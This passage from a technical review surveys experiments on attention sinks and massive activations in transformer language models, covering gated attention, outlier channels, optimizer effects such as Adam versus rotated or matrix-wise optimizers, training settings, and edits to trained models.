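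Massive activations disappeared in the models with key biases, but with the extra learned token, they appeared on that token. This is probably because a token has to acquire its distinctive key by passing through the layers, whereas a bias provides one from the start. Qiu, Huang and colleagues give much the same explanation for why they measured no massive activations in gpt-oss.

In a further experiment, the team replaced the key bias's zero value vector with a fixed nonzero one and increased its norm from run to run, to test what kind of attention target the heads need.

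| Length of the bias's value vector | Sink ratio on the bias | Sink ratio on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

As attending to the bias became a greater disadvantage, the sink moved back to the first token and massive activations returned. The model can learn a small value vector for the first token, but the bias's value vector was fixed. This is direct evidence that sinks in these models serve as no-ops. The loss hardly changed, so the model predicted about as well whether the bias or the first token served as the sink.

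The opposite experiment adds a softmax instead of relaxing one. Attention residuals, which Kimi K3 uses, weight the outputs of earlier layers with a second softmax over depth. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* reports that adding them to Llama-3.2-1B made sinks stronger and raised the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how heavy their tails are, from about 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers. Adding 1 to both softmax denominators allows tokens and layers to contribute nothing. Combined with a rule that gives less weight to layers whose heads mostly contribute nothing, this change lowered the largest activation by an average of 82% across three models. These models started from finished conventional checkpoints, so the results show how a trained model adapts, and training from scratch may produce different results.

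### Gated attention in larger models

Output gates have had the most extensive tests. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and in dense models of 1.7 billion. Their preferred gate multiplies each channel of a head's output separately:

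$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW),$$

where $Y$ is the output of attention, $X$ the normalized residual stream, $W$ a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. The share of attention on the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In the layer that the paper singles out, it fell from 83% to 4%. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the same comparison brought the mean largest activation down from about 1,053 to about 94.

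The gated model also predicted text better. After 400 billion tokens, its perplexity was 5.76, compared with 6.03 for the baseline. Extra parameters don't explain this, because a baseline with 16 more query heads, which add as many parameters as the gate, reached only 5.95. A much smaller gate with one number per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the non-linearity the gate adds and to the gate's sparseness, so it should not be credited to the missing sinks. Within a head, the value and output matrices are two consecutive linear maps, equivalent to a single linear map of limited rank. A gate between them adds a non-linearity and lets the head compute more. Gates placed after the output matrix, where they can't do this, barely helped, with a perplexity of 6.02. Wang observes that studies of gating agree that it helps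 but differ on why. For the question of whether sinks are replaceable, though, it is enough that the model without strong sinks is no worse.

The gate has to be specific to each head to suppress attention sinks. Rizwan and colleagues report that when all heads shared the same gate values, activations still fell, but 30.1% of attention stayed on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar result with a single gate per token, which removed most of the massive activations but left a sink ratio of 31.2%. The two percentages measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. Both runs still suggest that sinks regulate heads individually.

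Later work suggests the disappearance is less complete than it first appeared. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained versions of Pythia-410M with and without gates and inserted an end-of-text marker at chosen places in the input. When the marker was halfway through, gating weakened the sink without moving it. The marker was the strongest sink in 91% of cases without a gate and 89% with one, but its share of attention fell from 20% to 5.5%. The results were similar when the marker was three-quarters of the way through. In texts without a marker, the first position was the strongest sink in 58% of cases without a gate but only 17% with one. Gating apparently preserves the special role of marker tokens but removes most of the model's preference for an ordinary first word.

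Kim and colleagues also offer an account of how a gate prevents massive activations. During training, every token that attends to the first one sends a correction, or gradient, back to its value vector $v_1$. With a gate, the total is

$$\nabla_{v_1}L=\sum_t a_{t1}\,(G_t\odot\delta_t),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output for token $t$, and $G_t$ is the gate, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Without a gate, all those contributions arrive at full strength, and the first token's gradient was 25 times as large as the average token's. With a gate it was under 6 times as large. Earlier work by Yihong Chen and Quanming Yao had proposed that this concentrated gradient produces massive activations as a side effect. The measurements fit the proposal but don't prove it, because the gate changes the forward computation too.

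In the same models, the largest activation fell from 320 to 67 when averaged over layers and samples, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 29.5 to 28.0. In a released pair of models with 1 billion parameters, the largest activation fell from 11,840 to 87. Kim and colleagues trained simple linear predictors of the next token on the internal vectors of that pair. The predictors at first did far worse on the ungated model, but did about equally well on both once the researchers put every channel on the same scale and trained for longer. The massive activations had made the information harder to read out without adding to it or destroying it.

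When Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about 1 million parameters, a gate did not reproduce the published reduction in sinks. They attribute this to the models' small size, and the result from Pythia-410M supports this explanation, but no one has established how large a model must be for a gate to reduce sinks.

### The case that outliers are needed

Qiu, Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the gated-attention study, write that outliers "are not mere artifacts but have functional roles". They describe the role as rescaling, in which a large value enters a normalization and sets the size of everything else that passes through it. The two cases are softmax sinks and residual sinks, which are channels that are unusually large on nearly every token.

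The arithmetic for a residual sink closely resembles that for an attention sink. Suppose one channel holds the value $M$ and the other channels together have length $r$. After RMSNorm, the length of those others is

$$\frac{\sqrt D\,r}{\sqrt{r^2+M^2}} .$$

With 4,096 channels and all the others at 1, $r$ is about 64. After normalization, the others have a length of 64 if $M=0$, about 45 if $M=64$, and about 6 if $M=640$. By adjusting one channel, a block can scale down the whole vector that later blocks read. If the channel serves this purpose, little of its own value should reach those blocks, and the learned scales fit that prediction. In one of the team's models, channel 304 is the residual sink, and its RMSNorm scale falls as low as 0.004, while most scales are near 1. Similarly, an attention sink's small value vector keeps the sink token from adding much to the attention output.

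To test the idea, the team trained models of 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and suppressed the outliers in several ways, with and without a gate on attention. Clipping caps values in the residual stream at a limit. The sigmoid variant replaces the unbounded SiLU function in the feed-forward blocks with a bounded one, which produces smaller outliers. The table gives the final loss.

| Restriction | No attention gate | Attention gate |
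|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| Clipping at 10 | training diverged | 1.960 |
| Sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 1.975 | 1.955 |
| DynamicTanh for RMSNorm | 2.216 | 2.041 |

Without a gate, every restriction made the model worse, and clipping at 100 made training diverge. With a gate, even clipping at 10 worsened the result by only 0.003, and the sigmoid variant became slightly better than the original. Clipping alone can't explain the harm to the ungated models, because it did little harm to the gated one. This suggests that the outliers served a function that the gate can take over, and this combination of runs is the best evidence for that interpretation.

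DynamicTanh raised the loss more than any other restriction. Without a gate, the loss was 0.252 above the baseline, which makes perplexity almost 29% higher. The paper's figure of 0.259 is the gap to the gated baseline. Adding one gate on attention and another after each DynamicTanh reduced the gap to 0.018, measured against a comparable model with RMSNorm.

This contradicts the result of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whose DynamicTanh model performed as well as their baseline. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may account for much of the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043. DynamicTanh diverged at that rate, and the ungated DynamicTanh model converged only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline. If normalization helps mainly by permitting large steps, a comparison at small steps would not show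 the benefit. Larger models usually need smaller steps, so how much DynamicTanh hurts performance may also depend on model size, though neither paper tests this.

Next, the team gave the models substitutes for residual sinks. One is a learned scale for each channel, applied before RMSNorm, which lets a parameter enlarge a channel that is not large in the residual stream itself. The other, called GatedNorm, puts a small gate after each normalization:

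$$y'=\sigma\big(W_2\,\text{swish}(W_1y)\big)\odot y ,$$

where $y$ is the normalized vector and swish is another name for SiLU. Added to the model with gated attention, the learned scale lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. GatedNorm lowered them to 430 and 1.951. In a model of 24 billion parameters, GatedNorm removed the residual sink as well and raised the average over 11 tests from 52.7 to 54.8, although more than a third of that gain comes from a single mathematics test. It also made the model easier to compress. Rounding weights and activations to 4 bits cost 1.4 points with GatedNorm and 1.8 without.

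Gated attention alone left very large values in this model (2,800), whereas the gated models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues stayed near 200. Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute most of what remains to residual sinks. These also appeared in their linear-attention model, which had no softmax in its attention layers and no massive activations. Attention gates therefore reduce outliers that serve attention, while a different kind of outlier depends on RMSNorm.

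The paper shows that models use outliers to rescale and that training suffers when they can't. It acknowledges that it doesn't explain why training needs rescaling.

### What a working substitute shows

When a model with a gate does as well as one with sinks, the sinks are replaceable, but they may still have a function that the gate also performs. If they had no function, any substitute would work, and so would removing them without a substitute. Determining whether sinks have a function therefore requires looking at which substitutes work.

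The substitutes that remove sinks all let a head reduce its own output for a particular token in a particular context. Fixed gates and a bias on the values leave the sinks in place, and a single gate for all heads removes only some of them. If sinks were an idle by-product of softmax, we would not expect them to respond so selectively, unless the gate prevents them by some other route. The gradient account provides one, since a gate that varies between tokens can block individual contributions to the first token's gradient, while a fixed gate scales them all alike. But that account has trouble explaining the lengthened key bias, whose value vector was fixed and received no gradient. Heads still stopped attending to it once doing so added something to their output.

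The training runs suggest that attention sinks serve a function that several mechanisms can perform. The evidence that massive activations are functional is weaker. They appear when the model needs to build a sink out of a token and disappear when it doesn't, and the DynamicTanh and query-key runs produced many sinks with few or no massive activations. Where massive activations do have a function, it is to help create sinks, which other mechanisms can also do. The separate case that residual sinks are functional rests mainly on one team's experiments.

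This also narrows the dispute between Sun, Canziani and colleagues and Qiu, Huang and colleagues. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write that a model can do without sinks and be no worse for it, but their architectural evidence is a model with gates, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues would call a substitute for sinks. Except on DynamicTanh, the two groups disagree less about results than about whether "artifact" is a fair name for a component that has a function but can be replaced.

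Most design changes that remove sinks, including sigmoid attention, key biases, learned terms and gates, give the model another way to reduce a head's output. Narrow heads don't, and models with them had higher perplexity, but that can't be attributed to the loss of sinks because narrow heads are also worse at matching queries to keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also removed most sinks without a substitute by leaving short contexts out of the training loss, which cut the sink ratio to between 1.2% and 13.0% at a perplexity of 10.0 to 10.6. Those models worked with few sinks, but their training task had changed too, so the result doesn't show that a model also trained on short contexts could do without them. Any such experiment also has to rule out compensation by the feed-forward blocks, which can in principle cancel a head's unwanted output.

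## Training runs that change the optimizer, data or context length

Leaving short contexts out of the training loss removed most sinks without any change to the architecture, so the number of sinks depends partly on how a model is trained. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, may also affect this number.

### Why the optimizer could favour single channels

Massive activations and outlier features sit in a few fixed channels. This is odd, because the residual stream itself doesn't distinguish one channel from another. Suppose one applies the same rotation $Q$ to every token's vector and rotates the matrices that read from the stream and write to it to match. The model then computes the same function as before. RMSNorm permits this as long as it has no separate scale for each channel, because a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged:

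$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qh)=Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(h).$$

A huge value in one channel could therefore just as well be a moderate value in every channel. A value of 2,000 spread evenly over 4,096 channels becomes about 31 in each, which is too small to count as a massive activation, although the vector's length is unchanged.

Plain gradient descent respects this symmetry. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give the short proof. If $f$ is the loss and $f^{(R)}(w)=f(R^{\top}w)$ is the same loss in rotated coordinates, then the gradient rotates as well, and so does every step:

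$$Rw-\eta\,\nabla f^{(R)}(Rw)=R\,\big(w-\eta\,\nabla f(w)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Random starting weights usually have no preferred direction either, so gradient descent gives large values no reason to gather in single channels.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, breaks the symmetry. It scales the step for each weight $w_i$ separately:

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

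where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Take two weights with steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. Gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far as the second, but Adam moves both by about $\eta$. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees. The gradients become about 7.1 and 7.0, and Adam again takes equal steps along both axes. In the original coordinates, this is a move along the first axis alone. The direction of an Adam step thus depends on the choice of axes.

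The idea that this explains outlier channels goes back to a 2023 Anthropic study of the residual stream. According to later papers, the study ruled out limited numerical precision as the cause and found fewer outliers when training used randomly rotated coordinates.

### Rotating the gradients

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how the optimizer affects activation outliers in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and approaches the number of channels when one channel dominates. Average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which scale each weight's step separately. With gradient descent, it was 5.0 with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and 3.2 without. The gradient-descent models needed eight times as many steps, and the one without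 momentum still had a higher perplexity than the Adam model, 33.4 compared with 26.6.

The team then built OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Kurtosis fell to 3.0 at a perplexity of 26.8. When they restored a separate RMSNorm scale for each channel, kurtosis rose to 381, as expected from the symmetry argument, because these scales make channels distinguishable again.

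All these models used Miller's softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator. In longer runs, Kaul and colleagues varied the softmax and the optimizer separately. The last column gives the share of cases in which a head attends most to the first token.

| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | First token dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
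| Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 52.7% |
| Plus 1 | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 2.4% |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 42.4% |
| Plus 1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 318 | 1.9% |

OrthoAdam alone mostly removed the outlier features that ordinary tokens share, but the first token kept its sink and most of its spike. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing. The paper calls adaptive optimizers the main cause of outlier activations, but the table suggests that softmax and the optimizer together cause the massive activations on the first token. The symmetry argument also doesn't explain the first token's kurtosis of 446, which means that its spike stayed concentrated. Rotated gradients and a single normalization scale should have spread the spike over many channels.

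In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two changes together lowered the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without raising perplexity. Compressing the model by rounding its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578 without the changes, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 with them.

Maes and colleagues found that applying one random rotation to all the weights together slowed Adam's training of a GPT-2 model by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%. Rotating smaller groups of weights slowed training less. OrthoAdam rotates each weight matrix separately, which may be why it barely worsened perplexity. GPT-2 trained faster in coordinates computed from the gradients than in its usual ones. So the usual coordinates, which produce outlier channels, suit Adam better than random ones but aren't the best available.

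### Coordinates computed from the gradients

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested an optimizer of this kind called SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates that it computes from the gradients and keeps updating during training. In a conventional model with 125 million parameters, SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. This is better evidence than the slow gradient-descent runs, because the model with fewer outliers also trained better.

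Raising $\epsilon$ makes Adam less adaptive, especially for weights with small gradients. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this change brought peak kurtosis below 10, compared with over 600 in the ordinary run, but training slowed noticeably. At 125 million parameters, the same change reduced outliers less but did no harm.

These figures are not comparable with those of Kaul et al., because the measure in He et al. averages each channel's squared values over all tokens before computing kurtosis across channels. In a 512-token text, a single value of 2,000 gives a channel the same average as a value of about 88 on every token. The measure therefore can't distinguish massive activations from outlier features, and it doesn't cover attention sinks.

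An identity in the paper suggests why outliers might need an outlet. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens in $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2d\cdot\text{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

As the tokens' vectors become more alike, the right side grows, so either kurtosis or the correlation between channels must grow too. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer with the highest kurtosis was also the one where the tokens' vectors were most alike. Rotating the channels leaves the right side unchanged and only changes how the total is divided between the two terms on the left. This fits the paper's observation that the link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately.

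Muon, a newer optimizer, should also avoid favouring single channels. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, it rescales a whole gradient matrix at once. If $M$ is the running average of a weight matrix's gradient, the step is approximately

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(MM^{\top})^{-1/2}M .$$

Replacing $M$ with $QM$ changes the step from $\Delta W$ to $Q\,\Delta W$, so rotating the channels rotates the step in the same way. Developers usually still train embeddings with Adam, which leaves one source of asymmetry between channels. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

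Muon doesn't readily remove outliers from a model already trained with Adam. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) applied Muon to SigLIP2, an image-and-text model, and large outliers remained. This result doesn't apply to models trained with Muon from the start. The paper cites earlier research on optimizers like Muon as evidence that outliers are an artifact of AdamW, the common variant of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

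Chavan and colleagues also found that outliers grow from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three image models with increasingly extensive training, and attribute this growth to prolonged training with AdamW. But these released models differ in more than training length. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the number of training tokens in a controlled language model run, the largest activation halved instead of growing.

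### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

That run belongs to a series in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training of their 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows some of the runs. The value $\beta_2$ sets how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes.

| Training condition | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
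| Learning rate × ¼ | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Context of at most 256 tokens | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
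| Loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss on positions 2,048 to 4,096 only | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

In Gu and colleagues' smaller models, lower learning rates similarly delayed the sinks and made them rarer, even with more training steps to compensate. Batch size had no effect, but weight decay raised the sink ratio from 15.2% with none to 18.2% at the usual setting of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. At 5.0 the sinks disappeared, but the model also lost most of its ability to predict text.

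Sinks also depend on the amount of distinct training text. Gu and colleagues cut the training data from 5 billion tokens to as few as 50 million while keeping the number of steps fixed, so the smaller sets repeated many times. With too little data, sinks disappeared. The models also overfitted, but a further check indicated that overfitting did not cause the disappearance.

### Moving the sink by changing the data

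Training data can also determine where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink ratio at that position rose from 18.2% to 27.0%. A random token carries no information about the text, which may make it easier for heads to use as a sink. When the first two tokens were random, the sink moved mostly to the second position, with a ratio of 14.1% there and 2.0% at the first. The first token could still attend only to itself in this run, so that constraint doesn't guarantee a sink. When only the second token was random, the sink stayed on the first.

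The team also put one fixed token in the second or third position of every text, and the sink formed on that token. This makes sense because a token that never changes can acquire a reliable key without help from the early layers.

The attention mask also affects where sinks form and whether they form at all. Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another in both directions, and the fifth token became the sink. Gu and colleagues used a similar mask on the first five tokens, and the sink and massive activations both appeared on the same one of the five. When they instead let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens, sinks still formed on the first token of the text but not on the first token of each window. Small windows prevented sinks altogether.

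### When sinks and massive activations move apart

Under three of the training conditions in the table, sinks and massive activations moved in opposite directions despite their usual link. Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. When the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose tenfold and the sink ratio fell to 13.0%. Doubling the training tokens produced more sinks and smaller activations.

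Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from the long-context runs that sinks serve short-range prediction, since a head can ignore distant text by putting its spare attention on the first token. Apart from the first token, heads with sinks did mostly attend to nearby tokens. This explains the fall in the sink ratio, because later positions in a text can also draw on distant tokens, but it doesn't explain the rise in the largest activation.

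RMSNorm helps explain why a larger spike need not mean more sinks. If one of 4,096 channels holds 500 and the others hold 1, that channel makes up 98.4% of the vector's squared length. At 3,818 it makes up 99.97%, and at 38,470 nearly 100%. Beyond a certain size, further growth hardly changes the normalized input to later blocks. The need for a sink can therefore explain why an activation becomes large, but not why it reaches 38,000 rather than 1,800.

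Weight decay is a partial explanation, since it shrinks the large weights that produce the spike. The rest of the explanation may be that a vector's length still matters in the backward pass, which carries gradients from the loss back through the layers.

### How the patterns grow during training

In Gu and colleagues' standard 20,000-step run, sinks first appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened. In 2024, Tianyu Guo and colleagues used a small copying task to study how this growth might begin. According to Yang and Song's summary, the work connects sinks with heads that are active on some inputs and dormant on others, and with small value vectors and large residual-stream values that emerge together.

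Guo and colleagues describe the growth as mutual reinforcement. For example, suppose a head should add nothing for a certain token, and the first token's value vector happens to be slightly shorter than the others. Attending more to the first token then brings the output closer to zero, so training strengthens the sink. But the more attention the first token receives, the more its value vector contributes to the remaining error, so training shrinks that vector faster, which makes the first token an even better place to put attention.

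In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look to the gradients for a further explanation of large residual-stream values. In their account, which Kim and colleagues examined in gated models, the gradients from all the tokens that attend to the first token add up at its value vector. If 1,000 tokens each give the first token 80% of their attention, any component that their gradients share is multiplied by 800, while independent noise grows only about 25-fold. In four released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller ones that Chen's team trained, the first token's gradient at the input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. The team calls this concentration a gradient sink.

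RMSNorm can weaken such a gradient on its way back. Its output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so the longer a vector is, the less a given change to it matters. Ignoring the learned scales, the gradient shrinks by at least the factor

$$\text{rms}(h)=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt D}.$$

For a vector with 4,096 channels and a spike of 3,818, this factor is about 60, the same order of magnitude as the excess gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as regulators that keep concentrated gradients from disturbing the earlier layers.

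To test this, they trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by

$$\phi=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C},$$

where $C$ is a learned constant. The factor is close to 1 for long vectors and close to 0 for very short ones, such as a sink's, and it weakens their gradients too. In a model of 300 million parameters, the median gradient excess at the first token fell from 40 to 5.6. Sinks remained about as strong, but the first token's vector became much shorter. A 1-billion-parameter version behaved the same way and did about as well as its baseline on standard tests.

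V-scale changes the values as well as their gradients, so the team also trained a control that changes only the gradients. Sinks again persisted and massive activations shrank. Because the control leaves the forward computation unchanged, its result is the best evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations.

It doesn't establish that massive activations are useful as regulators, because they could also be a side effect of strong gradients. Since RMSNorm ignores length, the gradient that passes through it is perpendicular to the vector. A perpendicular step $\delta$ always makes a vector longer:

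$$\lVert h+\delta\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

Strong gradients could therefore lengthen the first token's vector even if the extra length had no benefit. This is only a sketch, because training changes token vectors only indirectly, through the weights. But it fits He and colleagues' finding that kurtosis grows mainly through higher-order terms in the learning rate, which grow fastest with step size. V-scale would reduce massive activations under either explanation.

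The gradient account also doesn't easily explain the three dissociations. If sinks create the pressure, fewer sinks should mean smaller activations, yet the largest activation, 42,365, appeared in a long-context run with a sink ratio of only 8.0%. The few remaining sinks might concentrate more gradient than usual, but testing this would require gradient measurements from those runs. Chen and colleagues don't rule out that the optimizer or the data contribute.

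### Signs of a sink a few layers ahead

A sink also forms anew each time a trained model reads a text, at some layer between input and output. Yang and Song asked whether the token vectors change before this happens. They arranged the vectors at each layer in a matrix and computed its singular values, which describe how variation among the tokens is spread across directions. They compared prompts only within the same model and layer, so that differences in depth could not explain the results.

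Adding the singular values to measurements of current attention improved predictions of whether a sink would form in the next layer, raising average precision (where 1 is a perfect ranking) from 0.857 to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the signal was clearest two to three layers ahead, but it varied between sets of prompts. For 372 new prompts in Qwen3, the improvement two layers ahead was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

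In Qwen3, sinks and extreme activations also appeared at different layers. Ten of 50 prompts produced a sink at layer 3 and the other 40 at layer 7, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. For the ten prompts with a sink at layer 3, the sink therefore came before the spike, as it did in Mistral when Kiya and colleagues moved the BOS token. The thresholds for an extreme activation started at 2,000, so smaller spikes may have been present earlier.

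Yang and Song then altered the singular values after a layer had computed its attention. This changed sinks in later layers more than random alterations of the same size did, so the shape of the token vectors affects sinks as well as predicting them. But the direction that weakened sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 has a counterpart in gpt-oss that strengthened them, and in Qwen2.5 the effect on attention in the next layer was only about two percentage points.

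### Why better-trained models tend to have more sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the sink ratio a proxy for "optimization health". In their runs, poor choices of learning rate or $\beta_2$ lowered the ratio, and longer training raised it. Sinks could be a byproduct of effective optimization or a useful solution that it finds.

A high sink ratio is neither necessary for a well-trained model nor proof of one. Keeping the learning rate constant raised the sink ratio to 56.8% but also worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. Gu and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the sink ratio, while the loss rose from 3.73 to 3.80. Conversely, gated models and the model scored on positions 1,024 to 4,096 had far fewer sinks than the baseline at about the same perplexity.

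In the key-bias runs of Gu and colleagues, the first token lost its sink when the model had another way to serve the sink's function. This favours the view that sinks are a useful solution, because a byproduct of optimization should still appear in a well-trained model with such an alternative. That view would also explain why sinks need enough training and varied data, since a head has to learn what to look for before it can benefit from ignoring everything else.

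The height of massive activations looks more like a byproduct. It varied from 1,848 to 12,275 between runs that differed only in weight decay or training length, and the model with the lower value was better. A spike must be large enough to dominate RMSNorm if the model uses it to build a sink, but most of its height beyond that point seems to depend on how training treats weights and gradients.

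## Removing or altering the patterns in trained models

Training runs show which conditions produce attention sinks and massive activations, while editing a trained model tests whether it relies on them. If the model breaks down after an edit, that doesn't show why training produced the pattern or whether another model could work without it.

Suppose one block always adds 500 to a channel and a later block always subtracts 500. Together they have no net effect, but deleting the first step leaves −500 in the channel, which may ruin the output. The edit itself can also cause damage. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines experiments that zero one attention head at a time. It concludes that a drop in performance supports a causal claim only if researchers have checked what the edit does inside the model, used a measure that is not already near its minimum or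 maximum, and compared the result with matched controls on new data. In its example, zeroing the five most important heads had a clearly larger effect than zeroing random heads or heads from the same layers, but the evidence that those five heads served one particular task was not robust.

### Dropping the first tokens

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. Developers can limit the cache by keeping only the most recent tokens. In an early test, Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 with the 1,024 most recent tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent. Replacing the original four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the improvement depended on having tokens in those positions but little on what the tokens were.

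As in the four-key head, deleting a sink inflates a head's output. If the sink receives a share $a$ of the attention, deleting it multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a)$, which is 20 when $a$ is 95%. The inflation occurs in many heads at once.

Perplexity rose much less in some other models. Dropping the first four tokens from the cache, rather than keeping them, raised it from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B and from 12.1 to 21.6 in Pythia-12B, but from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B and from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B. Keeping only the first token brought Llama-2-7B's perplexity down to 11.9, so a full recovery required several. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this requirement comes from the training data. Llama-2's developers inserted BOS tokens before cutting the text into pieces, so each piece began with a mostly random token.

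### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama-2-7B, at most four values, to zero in layer 2, where they first appear, and let the computation continue. Perplexity became too large to represent, and average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy stayed at 69%.

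Setting a massive activation to zero removes its whole value, while replacing it with its average removes only its variation between texts. The difference in effect implies that the model depends on a large constant in these channels but does not measurably use the variation. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases, fixed numbers that a model adds regardless of the input.

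RMSNorm makes this result less surprising. The exact height of a large spike barely affects the normalized vector, so later blocks could hardly use any information the height might encode.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests on 17 models with massive activations. Averaging had almost no effect on any of them, but the effect of zeroing varied greatly. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for ten of the models.

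| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

A model that gave equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, which is 32,000 for Llama-2. The edited Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B do far worse than this uniform baseline, so they must be giving high probability to wrong tokens. This looks more like a malfunction in the later layers than the loss of one useful ability.

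Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models degrade when their massive activations are altered. In the Gemma-3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model breaks down while the smaller and larger ones barely change. Models whose massive activations jump within a few layers, stay constant and then drop sharply tend to degrade more, but Gemma-7B doesn't follow this pattern.

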